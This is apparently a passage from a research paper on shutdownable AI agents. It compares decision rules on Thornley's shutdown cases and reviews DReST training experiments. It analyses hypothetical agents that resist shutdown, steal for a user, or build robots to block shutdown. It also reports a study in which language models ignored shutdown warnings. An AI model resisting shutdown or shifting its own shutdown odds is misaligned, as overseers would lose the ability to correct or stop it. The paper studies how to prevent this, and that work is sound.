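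No ranking can avoid every such problem. The 2020 post on Hurwicz's criterion shows that structure, permutation and merging are inconsistent with a stronger dominance axiom, on which an option ranks higher if it is at least as good in every state and better in one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson found the same conflict independently and uses it to argue against merging. On the length-by-length set, the stronger axiom is the cost test, so a ranking that passes the test must violate one of the other three axioms. The repaired Hurwicz rule violates merging, but a weighted sum can violate permutation instead. For example, if each of the three new lengths gets a third of the old one's weight, Invest wins again by 3 to 2.

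## The rules compared on five shutdown cases

On the length-by-length set, an agent following any of the rules so far allows shutdown if resisting would leave it worse off at every length. The rules give different results when an option is worse at one length and better at another. Thornley describes several such choices and settles them with Neutrality+, his rule of adding up the expected utilities at each length.

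### Adding up the lengths

The rule applies to any two lotteries, X and Y, that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. As before, $u_i(X)$ is X's expected utility given length $i$. The agent always chooses X over Y if

$$\sum_i u_i(X)>\sum_i u_i(Y).$$

An ordinary expected utility maximiser compares $\sum_i P_i(X)\,u_i(X)$ with $\sum_i P_i(Y)\,u_i(Y)$, where $P_i(X)$ is the probability of length $i$ under X. Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out of the comparison.

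The resulting agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes. Its actual beliefs about shutdown can be accurate, because it doesn't act on them. Thornley sees this as an advantage over giving an agent the false belief that shutdown is impossible, since the agent might find out that the belief is false or distort its other beliefs to protect it. He also contrasts his rule with proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman, whose agents act as though they will certainly never be shut down. Those agents would make long-term investments even when shutdown was almost sure to come before the investments paid off.

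To derive the rule, Thornley assumes Neutrality, transitivity, the Ramsey Yardstick (which fixes how a gain at one length counts against a loss at another) and the weak form of Independence that he uses with it. If one option dominates the other, Neutrality alone settles the choice. The rest of the proof covers pairs like Invest (0, 3) and Exploit (1, 1), where each option is better at one length. With those numbers, it runs as follows:

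1. Take a slightly worse version of Invest that scores (0, 2.5) and makes both lengths equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to this lottery.
2. Move 1.25 units of utility from length 2 to length 1, which gives (1.25, 1.25). The lengths are equally likely and the gain equals the loss, so by the Ramsey Yardstick the agent is indifferent to the change.
3. The new lottery beats Exploit at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Exploit.
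4. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

Invest's actual probabilities for the two lengths are 0.01 and 0.99, but they don't matter after step 1, because Neutrality lets us compare Invest with a lottery that has quite different ones. When there are more than two lengths, the proof repeats step 2 on one pair at a time, and the weak Independence condition covers the unchanged lengths. Since X's total is higher than Y's, enough of these transfers always produce a lottery that beats Y.

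Neutrality+ keeps every preference that Neutrality gives and also ranks the same-length lotteries that Neutrality leaves unranked. Thornley argues that the agent meets only same-length lotteries in deployment. If so, its preferences there are complete. He calls the role of the agent's incomplete preferences "vital but indirect". Developers create these incomplete preferences in training by giving the agent choices between different lengths, and the preferences later make the agent ignore the probabilities of the lengths.

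### Five choices

The second case, Evidence of Power, changes the choice between Allow and Resist. The paperclip agent takes surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects to make ten paperclips in the second timestep instead of two. Thornley calls the option of resisting in this case Resist\*.

In the third case, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can Work, which adds \$1 legally, or Steal, which adds \$2 but makes early shutdown very likely. If it reaches the second timestep, it adds another \$100 either way.

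The last two cases involve what Soares and his colleagues called managing the news. An agent makes \$1 in each of its first two timesteps and is about to see a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will certainly reach a third timestep but make nothing in it. If it lands the other way, the agent will probably last only two timesteps, but would make \$3 in the third if it got there. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands the second way. The robot is free in one case and costs \$1 in the other.

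| Option | Chance of the longer length | Score at the shorter length | Score at the longer length | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invest | 0.99 | 0 | 3 | 2.97 |
| Allow | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist\* | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Work | 0.99 | 1 | 101 | 100 |
| Steal | 0.01 | 2 | 102 | 3 |
| Don't Interfere | 0.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Build Robot (free) | 0.9 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.2 |
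| Build Robot (costs \$1) | 0.9 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.2 |

The robot raises the score at the longer length because it changes the mix of outcomes at that length. Given that the agent lasts three timesteps, the chance that it has made the extra \$3 is one in six without the robot and four in nine with it.

The next table shows what each rule picks. The lotteries are Thornley's, but the comparison is new because he applies only his own conditions to them. As before, $\alpha$ is the Hurwicz rule's weight on the worst score.

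| Choice | Sum | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz rule | Levi, then maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit (1, 1) or Invest (0, 3) | Invest | Exploit | Invest | Invest if $\alpha<2/3$ | Exploit |
| Allow (1, 3) or Resist\* (0, 10) | Resist\* | Allow | Resist\* | Allow if $\alpha>7/8$ | Allow |
| Work (1, 101) or Steal (2, 102) | Steal | Steal | Steal | Steal | Steal |
| Don't Interfere (2, 2.5) or free Build Robot (2, 3.33) | Build Robot | Tie | Build Robot | Build Robot if $\alpha<1$ | Tie |
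| Don't Interfere (2, 2.5) or costly Build Robot (1, 2.33) | Don't Interfere | Don't Interfere | Don't Interfere | Don't Interfere | Don't Interfere |

Levi's procedure matches maximin in all five cases because each menu has only two options. With two options, his first stage removes one only if the other beats it at every length, and maximin would reject that option anyway. If developers require every length to have positive weight, the first stage also breaks the tie over the free robot in favour of building it.

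### Why an agent that invests also resists

Maximin allows shutdown in Evidence of Power, where the sum and minimax regret don't, but a maximin agent also turns down an investment that has a 0.99 chance of paying off. Both results have the same cause. An agent that invests gives up 1 at the shorter length and gains 2 at the longer, while one that picks Resist\* gives up 1 and gains 7. With two options, the sum and minimax regret depend only on these gains and losses, so an agent that invests under either rule will also pick Resist\*, which gains more for the same loss.

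The two choices differ in their effect on shutdown. Investing leaves the chance of a second timestep at 0.99, while resisting raises it from 0.1 to 0.9. A neutral agent ignores these probabilities, which is why it allows shutdown in the original version of the case. But if resisting also brings a high enough score at the longer length, the agent treats it like any other good investment.

Under the Hurwicz rule, no value of $\alpha$ makes the agent both invest and allow shutdown, because it invests only if $\alpha$ is below 2/3 and allows shutdown only if $\alpha$ is above 7/8. Values between these thresholds are the worst, since the agent then refuses the investment and resists shutdown. At $\alpha=0.75$, for example, Exploit beats Invest by 1 to 0.75 and Resist\* beats Allow by 2.5 to 1.5.

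### Changing the scales

These results assume that a dollar or a paperclip counts the same at both lengths, and that zero means the same at both. The table shows the first two choices under other assumptions.

| Change | Maximin | Sum and minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exploit, Allow | Invest, Resist\* |
| Add 5 to every score at the shorter length | Invest, Resist\* | Invest, Resist\* |
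| Add 2 to every score at the shorter length | Invest, Allow | Invest, Resist\* |
| Divide every score at the longer length by 10 | Exploit, Allow | Exploit, Allow |
| Make immediate shutdown possible, with a score of 0 | Tie, tie | Invest, Resist\* |

Adding 5 at the shorter length gives Allow (6, 3) and Resist\* (5, 10). Their worst scores are now 3 and 5, so a maximin agent chooses Resist\*. Its caution in Evidence of Power therefore depends on a constant that we could not infer from any pattern of choices.

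Adding 2 gives the result developers would want. Exploit has a worst score of 1 and Invest has 2, so a maximin agent invests. Allow has a worst score of 3 and Resist\* has 2, so the agent also allows shutdown. Any constant between 1 and 3 works. I don't think developers could rely on this, because the right constant depends on the stakes. If both investments paid ten times as much, the agent would invest only if the constant were above 10, and it would then resist in Evidence of Power.

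Changing the units can make an agent that uses the sum or minimax regret allow shutdown. If every score at the longer length is multiplied by $k$, Allow's largest regret is $7k$ and Resist\*'s is 1, so an agent using minimax regret allows shutdown if $k$ is below 1/7. But Exploit's largest regret is $2k$ and Invest's is 1, so the agent invests only if $k$ is above 1/2. The sum has the same two thresholds, so under either rule no single choice of units makes the agent both invest and allow shutdown.

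Developers may also have less control over the units than this suggests. They can train an agent to treat a dollar at one length as worth a dollar at another. But the agent in Evidence of Power cares about paperclips instead, because its training went wrong, and it might treat a paperclip at one length as worth any number of paperclips at another.

The last row of the table is the most damaging for maximin. In this case, shutdown might also come before the agent has done anything, which leaves it with a total of 0 whatever it chose. Every option then has a worst score of 0, so maximin can't separate any of them. The Hurwicz rule in effect compares only the best scores, so for any $\alpha$ below 1 the agent invests and resists. Assuming that shutdown could come this early is reasonable, because Thornley defends same-length lotteries by arguing that a competent agent never rules out a length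 that might occur. Leximin still works here because it moves on to the second-worst scores and picks Exploit and Allow, so developers who want maximin's caution would need leximin to get it.

### Replies on evidence of power

Thornley grants that a neutral agent may resist in Evidence of Power but expects such cases to cause little trouble. One reason is that allowing shutdown and surviving is also good news, since it suggests that people are willing to let the agent continue its work. He expects this to outweigh the evidence of power, because agents will probably be less certain about what people will do than about their own abilities. With the numbers above, it would have to raise the value of Allow at the longer length from three paperclips to more than nine for the sum to favour Allow.

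His second reason is that surviving is stronger evidence of power if the agent hardly tried. An agent that resists will therefore prefer to spend very little on it, and will probably fail. He illustrates this by adding a third option:

| Option | Chance of length 2 | Scores | Sum | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.1 | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Resist\* with many resources | 0.9 | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
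| Resist\* with few resources | 0.1001 | (0, 11) | 11 | 0 | 1 |

By Neutrality, the agent prefers resisting with few resources to resisting with many. An agent that follows the sum then resists, but this raises its chance of surviving by only 0.0001.

The reply doesn't carry over to minimax regret. Both forms of resistance have a largest regret of 1, so an agent that breaks ties at random will sometimes put many resources into resisting and have a 0.9 chance of succeeding. Developers would have to remove dominated options first, as they would to make the rule pass the cost test in general. Levi's first stage already rules out resisting with many resources, since that option isn't best under any weighting of the two lengths.

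Thornley adds that the evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own power and of how people will behave, whereas resisting always uses up resources. People can also make resisting less attractive by training agents to dislike it, or by pledging to stop supporting and trading with any agent they catch doing it. He thinks that even a "weak and patchy" aversion would help. In the original two-option case, an aversion worth more than three paperclips at each length would make the sum favour Allow. That is more than the one paperclip resisting uses up, but well below the seven the agent stands to gain at the longer length.

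### Replies on recklessness

Every rule in the comparison picks Steal, and any rule that passes the cost test must do so, because Steal is worth a dollar more at both lengths. The user would much rather the agent worked, because the expected total is \$100 from working and \$3 from stealing. An agent that steals will probably be shut down before it can earn the other \$100.

Thornley accepts this as a downside of Neutrality. He points out that an agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people don't like, however they train it. A neutral agent that steals still lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about acting legally. In his example, retraining lowers the value of stealing by \$2 at each length. Steal then scores (0, 100) and Work scores (1, 101), so the agent works, as it would with any penalty above \$1.

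He offers this as a partial answer to the worry that developers have only one chance to align a powerful agent. On his proposal, they have to get POST right the first time but can correct the agent's other preferences later. I find this persuasive for mistakes like a \$2 theft, which people can notice and put right. It is less reassuring if the first reckless act does lasting damage, because shutting the agent down won't undo it.

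Neutral agents can still take care to avoid some dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count. He imagines a rubbish-collecting robot that is certain to receive the signal after four timesteps. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of scoring 4 or 0, for an expected score of 2. If it waits one timestep for the traffic to clear, it will score 3. Only one trajectory length is possible, so the agent maximises expected utility and waits.

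A neutral agent might also block shutdown by accident. In another of Thornley's cases, the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button. Building there is the best way to make paperclips, so no rule that respects Neutrality would stop the agent. He proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

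### Replies on managing the news

If building the robot requires no resources, Build Robot is as good as Don't Interfere at the shorter length and better at the longer one. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the robot, even though building it raises the chance of a third timestep from 0.6 to 0.9. Maximin produces a tie only because it doesn't count the gain at the longer length.

Thornley stresses that the agent has to commit before the toss. Suppose it waits, sees the coin land the second way and then considers paying \$1 to resist. Counting only what it makes from then on, it would make \$1 or \$4 if it did nothing, depending on the length, and \$0 or \$3 if it resisted. Resisting is now worse at both lengths, so the agent does nothing.

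The cost of committing also matters. At \$1, Build Robot is worse at both lengths, and all five rules reject it. At smaller costs, maximin still rejects the robot, but the sum and minimax regret reject it only if it costs more than about 42 cents. That threshold rises with the stakes. If the agent stood to make \$300 in the third timestep instead of \$3, then under either of those two rules it would build any robot that cost less than about \$42.

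To illustrate his point that agents will usually commit themselves openly, Thornley compares a covert robot that costs \$1 with an overt one that costs 50 cents. The overt robot has a 0.99 chance of getting the agent shut down immediately, compared with 0.01 for the covert one. Immediate shutdown is worth 0 with both robots, and the overt robot is better at the other two lengths, so a neutral agent picks the overt one. Maximin undermines this reply too, because both robots have a worst score of 0, and an agent that breaks ties at random will sometimes build the covert one.

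The remaining commitments take little effort and are hard to notice. Thornley thinks the agent would probably commit to shutting down immediately unless it got the very best news. The longer trajectories would then have good outcomes, and the agent would also have little to gain from resisting shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that proposals like this one carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents safer by making them perform worse. He thinks some such losses in performance are worth accepting, such as those from protecting privacy or reducing bias. Whether this one is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and he argues that nobody has shown such resistance to be likely.

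As part of his case, Thorstad cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models carried on anyway 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that clearer instructions may fix much of the problem. But as he acknowledges, the task involved no serious harm, and a single study of one task is weak evidence about what agents would do in a catastrophe.

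His other reason is that neutral agents give up performance. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. They give an agent full marks for usefulness if it collects as much as it can in the length of time it chooses. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the time it starts with, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An agent that presses the button half the time collects 3 on average, and one that always presses it collects 4, but both get full marks. Making the second coin more valuable would widen this difference without limit, as in Thorstad's game with the delay button, but wouldn't change the usefulness scores.

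*Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But to score well on that measure, an agent would have to choose the longer trajectory every time, which would violate POST. In this grid, an agent that doesn't try to decide how long it runs therefore collects fewer coins on average than one that always chooses the longer trajectory.

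I think that loss is reasonable when people control how long the agent runs, because a user who wants the second coin can leave it running. Thornley makes a similar assumption when he says neutral agents can be useful if people keep the probability of early shutdown small.

Work or Steal is a better example for Thorstad, because the agent's own conduct causes the early shutdown. If the second timestep were worth \$1 million rather than \$100, stealing would cost the user about \$980,000 in expectation, and the agent would still steal for an extra dollar. Retraining removes the temptation to steal, but the agent will make the same kind of mistake with any small gain that developers haven't yet taught it to refuse. Choosing a different rule wouldn't help, since every rule that passes the cost test gives the same answer.

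## Sequences of choices and evidence from trained agents

An agent that makes a sequence of choices can apply a rule once, to pick a whole plan, or again at every step, and the results may differ. An agent that completes its preferences with maximin or minimax regret may therefore choose a plan and then abandon it.

### A plan the agent abandons

In a new example with familiar options, an agent looks after its user's money and applies its rule to the length-by-length set. It first chooses between Borrow, which scores (3, 0), and tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it borrows. If the coin lands tails, it chooses between Exploit (1, 1) and Invest (0, 3). Both decisions come before any possible shutdown, and neither the decisions nor the toss affects the probabilities of the two lengths. A plan's score at each length is therefore the average of its scores after heads and after tails.

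| When the agent chooses | Option | Scores | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Borrow | (3, 0) | 0 | 1.5 |
| At the start | Toss, then exploit on tails | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | **1** |
| At the start | Toss, then invest on tails | (1.5, 1.5) | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| After tails | Exploit | (1, 1) | **1** | 2 |
| After tails | Invest | (0, 3) | 0 | **1** |

Before a coin flip, a maximin agent plans to invest if the coin lands tails. Borrowing gives a good result at length 1 and investing gives a good result at length 2, so a plan that could lead to either has a good average result at both lengths. After tails, the agent can no longer borrow, and investing would leave the user with nothing at length 1, so the agent exploits instead.

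An agent using minimax regret reverses its plan in the opposite direction. At the start, the \$3 available from borrowing gives investing high regret at length 1, so the agent plans to exploit. After tails, borrowing is no longer available for comparison, so the agent invests.

In this example, a Hurwicz agent behaves like the maximin agent if $\alpha$ is above 2/3 and otherwise never abandons a plan. Levi's procedure, with security as its second stage, gives the same reversal as maximin. Thornley's sum ranks investing above exploiting both times, because averaging each plan with the same result halves the difference between their totals but doesn't change which is larger.

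A similar reversal can make an agent resist shutdown. Take the bonus set with $d$ between −10 and 10, and suppose that T, which leads to certain early shutdown with two paperclips, is available only at the first step. If the agent turns T down, it then chooses between Allow and Resist. A regret agent favours Allow while T is available and Resist once T is gone, as shown in the earlier comparison. It therefore plans to turn T down and allow shutdown but then resists, so anyone who inspected its plan at the start would have wrongly expected it to allow shutdown.

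Maximin has no such reversals on that set, because there the agent acts like an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

### Ways to stay consistent

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, considers three standard ways to handle a sequence of choices. A naive agent looks ahead and picks its favourite plan at every step, which produced the reversals above. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the choices it expects to make later. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers something else.

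A sophisticated maximin agent knows that it will exploit after tails, so it doesn't plan to invest. It still tosses the coin, because tossing and then exploiting has a worst score of 0.5, while borrowing has a worst score of 0. But it would pay almost \$1 at each length for a device that forced it to invest, because that would raise its worst score from 0.5 to 1.5. In the example with T, a sophisticated regret agent foresees that it would resist shutdown, so it compares only T and Resist. It chooses T, which leads to certain early shutdown.

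A resolute regret agent would turn T down and allow shutdown as planned. But resoluteness can also make a neutral agent carry out a kind of resistance that it would otherwise reject. In the earlier example with lotteries X, Y and Z, a neutral agent favoured a plan for such resistance before a coin toss but not after it. Thornley replied that the agent would use up resources by binding itself to the plan, but a resolute agent needs no device to bind itself.

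A resolute agent's response to a shutdown request partway through a plan therefore depends on what it decided before the request. Developers would have to check what the agent planned to do in that case, and the plan might cover a great many cases.

Another remedy is to restrict which sets of functions maximin may use. The reversal occurs because, at the start, the agent takes the worst length for the plan as a whole, while after tails it takes the worst length for that branch alone. If the set must also include functions that score heads at one length and tails at the other, a plan's worst score is the average of its worst scores on each branch. This average is 0.5 for exploiting and 0 for investing, so the agent plans to exploit and does so.

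But this restriction makes the agent fail the cost test. If the agent could also choose at the start an option that makes 60 cents at either length, that option would score 0.6 and beat both plans, even though tossing and then investing makes an average of \$1.50 at either length. If the option also raised the chance of length 2, the agent would be giving up 90 cents at each length for a longer expected run. Shrinking the set to a single function would also remove the reversals, but it would leave the agent with no preference gaps.

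A regret agent can avoid both reversals above by continuing to count options it has lost. If it still counts Borrow after tails, its largest regret is 2 for exploiting and 3 for investing, so it keeps to its plan. If it still counts T, it allows shutdown. But if it had also turned down L, which offers certain late shutdown with two paperclips, it would resist shutdown. Its willingness to shut down would then depend on its history as well as its current options.

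### Whether the gaps fill anyway

Some critics think a capable agent would complete its own preferences even if nobody gave it a secondary rule. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using the example of two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both want to.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
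| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps. Each could agree to give up his veto with some probability. They can choose these probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which makes both better off in expectation.

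Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with preferences like this pair's has an incentive to commit to a complete ranking, perhaps one it picks at random. The argument applies to the gaps in Thornley's proposal because those gaps remain when one option is improved.

This kind of completion differs from maximin. If both men always give up their vetoes, they jointly rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third, which is also the order of their summed utilities (5, 4 and 3). Maximin ties anchovy with mushroom, since each has a worst score of 1. The probabilities in the contract also depend on which swaps the men expect, so the utilities alone are not enough to predict them.

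In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument assumes an agent that judges each swap in isolation. He proposes the Caprice Rule for an agent that looks ahead. The agent rules out any sequence of swaps if another available sequence does at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one, and it chooses at random among the rest. An agent that knows it can later swap anchovy for pepperoni will swap mushroom for anchovy, even though it doesn't prefer anchovy to mushroom.

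Wentworth answers that agents usually don't know which swaps they will get to make. Thornley responds by using probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it can later swap anchovy for pepperoni, and that it would swap if it could. Accepting anchovy then gives it an even chance of ending up with either topping. With the pizza utilities, that chance is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, while mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so the agent accepts. If the agent doesn't know that a swap is possible, it may miss a gain, but that gives it no reason to change its preferences.

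Thornley concedes that a designer or training process that looks ahead might fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. He also accepts that an agent following the Caprice Rule might be indifferent to having its gaps filled. An indifferent agent won't protect its gaps, which matters to developers who want them to last.

Petersen offers a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier step. He proves that an agent following this rule never takes a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could foresee. He also considers trammelling, in which repeated choices gradually reduce the options the agent is willing to choose between. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead, and that it can happen when unexpected options appear, but only to a limited extent.

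Petersen sorts options into classes. The agent can compare any two options in the same class, but no two from different classes. For an agent that satisfies POST, each trajectory length can be such a class. The limit is that the agent always remains willing to choose at random between at least as many options as there are classes. With two lengths, these would be the best short trajectory and the best long one. If maximin or another secondary rule ranked trajectories of different lengths, it would usually leave only one of these two options.

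Wentworth, commenting on Petersen's post, objects that this random choice happens only once. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If nobody presses the shutdown button in that plan, the agent may stop people from pressing it. Such an agent could pass the gap test before it starts the plan and fail it halfway through.

Petersen agrees that leaving both lengths open at the start isn't enough to make an agent shut down when asked. Leaving them open is meant to support a condition much like Neutrality. An agent that doesn't mind which length it gets has no reason to shift probability between lengths, and Thornley's further conditions are meant to stop it from resisting shutdown. But Petersen says he hasn't yet formally worked out how his rule would combine with those conditions.

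Thornley grants that an agent that plans ahead to avoid losses may act as if it had completed its preferences, but denies that this would make it resist shutdown. He argues that filling a gap adds a preference without reversing an existing one, and the agent already prefers Allow to Resist because resisting leaves it worse off at each trajectory length. He also argues that the agent could fill a gap between a short trajectory and a long one only by facing a choice between them, and that competent agents never face such a choice because they never treat the other lengths as impossible.

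This reply works if the agent's preferences come from the length-by-length set, where unanimity already ranks Allow above Resist. On the bonus set, unanimity doesn't rank the two, so completing the preferences can produce resistance. Even on the length-by-length set, the reply doesn't cover Evidence of Power, where unanimity doesn't settle the choice and both the sum and minimax regret favour resisting.

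### Agents trained to vary their length

Experiments have begun testing whether training can create the gaps. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. In the main example, a run lasts four timesteps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

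The agents played the same grid many times in a row, and they couldn't tell one run from another. Their reward for a coin worth $c$ in the $i$-th run was

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9. They call this Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

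Suppose an agent has had seven long runs and three short ones, where an even split would have been five of each. In the eleventh run, the formula multiplies the reward by $0.9^2=0.81$ if the agent chooses a long run and by $0.9^{-2}\approx 1.23$ if it chooses a short one. The agent can't alternate on purpose, because it doesn't know which run it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that it can maximise its expected reward only by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as much as possible at each length.

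In a follow-up, Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in new grids. They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written prompts. In one prompt, the task is to write a policy memo, which can score 7 or 6 by the default shutdown time, or 10 or 8 with extra time. The model should choose at random between the 7 and the 10, and never take the 6 or the 8.

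Neutrality in the table is the entropy of the lengths an agent chooses. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins or points that the agent gets at the length it chose. The baselines are agents with an ordinary reward for coins, or the language models before this training.

| System | Neutrality: baseline | Neutrality: DReST | Usefulness: baseline | Usefulness: DReST |
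|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, main grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, new prompts | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, new prompts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A neutrality score of 0.75 corresponds to a 79–21 split, so the networks still leaned noticeably toward one length in new grids. They scored higher on usefulness than the default agents in those grids, but lower in the training grids. Usefulness is measured relative to the chosen length, so the scores don't include the loss of performance that Thorstad objects to.

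The formula divides by $m$ so that both lengths offer the same maximum reward, but developers may not know $m$ for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division and trained agents in a grid with a coin worth 1 at one length and a coin worth between 0.01 and 100 at the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an 89–11 split, which is a strong leaning toward one length. Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent would still not give anything up to shift probability between lengths, since it could have chosen its favoured length without giving anything up.

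Cullen and colleagues tested directly whether models would accept a lower score at each possible shutdown time to make one of those times more likely. In one of 500 prompts, a model is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 0.6 chance of shutdown after 60,000 timesteps and a 0.4 chance of shutdown after 110,000. The draft would score 4 at the earlier time and 9 at the later one. The model can change the chances to 0.3 and 0.7, but this takes time, so the draft would then score 3 or 8. The change raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score by one point at either shutdown time.

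| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where this is the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The training prompts contained no uncertainty about when shutdown would come, so this is evidence that randomising over lengths makes a model less willing to give something up to influence the length. But a neutral agent would never do so, and these models still put a probability of 0.23 to 0.30 on it. If they sampled their answers, they would fail the cost test in about one in four choices. Always taking the most likely answer would mean they almost never failed, but they could then no longer choose between lengths at random.

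The experiments also involve small models or simple agents, and the prompts give every probability and score explicitly. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that training advanced agents to be neutral might be hard for the same reasons as aligning them, but they expect it to be easier because neutrality is a simpler goal.

Neither experiment used maximin, minimax regret or the Hurwicz rule to fill the agents' preference gaps. DReST rewards an agent for choosing lengths at random, whereas these rules usually pick the same length every time. On the policy memo prompt, for example, a minimax regret agent with equally large positive and negative bonuses would always ask for extra time, so it would score 0 on neutrality. The results therefore suggest that developers can train preference gaps into an agent, at least approximately, but don't show what would happen if the agent then applied one of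 the rules.

### Identifying a completion from behaviour

Developers could find out which completion an agent has, if any, by running four kinds of trial. They would need to repeat each one, because a single choice doesn't show whether the agent chose at random.

1. Offer a short trajectory and a long one, then improve one of them slightly. If the agent chooses at random both times, it has a preference gap. If it chooses at random only before the improvement, it was indifferent. If it always takes the long one, developers can keep improving the short one until the agent switches. The improvement needed measures the agent's bonus for length. An agent that never switches puts length first.
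2. Offer a shift in the probabilities of the lengths that lowers the agent's score at every length. An agent that always refuses, at any price and in either direction, passes the cost test. One that reliably pays up to some price has a completion with a bonus for one length. One that sometimes pays at random may be following unanimity on the bonus set.
3. Add an option that the agent doesn't choose. If this changes its choice among the original options, it may be using minimax regret. On the bonus set, a regret agent switches from Resist to Allow when T appears. A Hurwicz agent with $\alpha=0.5$ makes the same choices between any two options, but it takes T itself when T appears.
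4. Rescale the payoffs at one length. If the agent adds up dollars or minimises regret, and counts a dollar equally at both lengths, it switches from Invest to Exploit once the payoffs at the longer length fall below half their original size. A different switching point reveals different units. If it keeps investing however small those payoffs become, it may be measuring them against the best available result at that length.

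The following choices help identify the rule of an agent that passes the second trial. All options are same-length lotteries, and "random" means that the rule ranks the options equally and the agent picks either.

| Choice | Sum | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) or (1, 2) | (1, 3) | Random | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 2, 5) or (1, 1.5, 5) | (1, 2, 5) | Random | (1, 2, 5) | Random |
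| Exploit or Invest | Invest | Exploit | Invest | Invest |
| The same, with a third option scoring (2.9, 0) | Invest | Exploit | Exploit | Invest |
| Exploit or Invest, with payoffs at the longer length divided by 10 | Exploit | Exploit | Exploit | Exploit |
| Exploit or Invest, with a \$5 refund at the shorter length | Invest | Invest | Invest | Invest |

The last two rows are informative only when compared with the original choice between Exploit and Invest. Dividing the payoffs makes every agent except the maximin agent switch. The refund makes only the maximin agent switch, because the others in the table either ignore constants or, in the Hurwicz agent's case, happen to have a weight at which the refund doesn't change the choice.

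Levi's procedure with maximin as its second stage matches plain maximin in every row except the one with the third option. In that row, the first stage removes Exploit, and the agent chooses at random between Invest and the third option.
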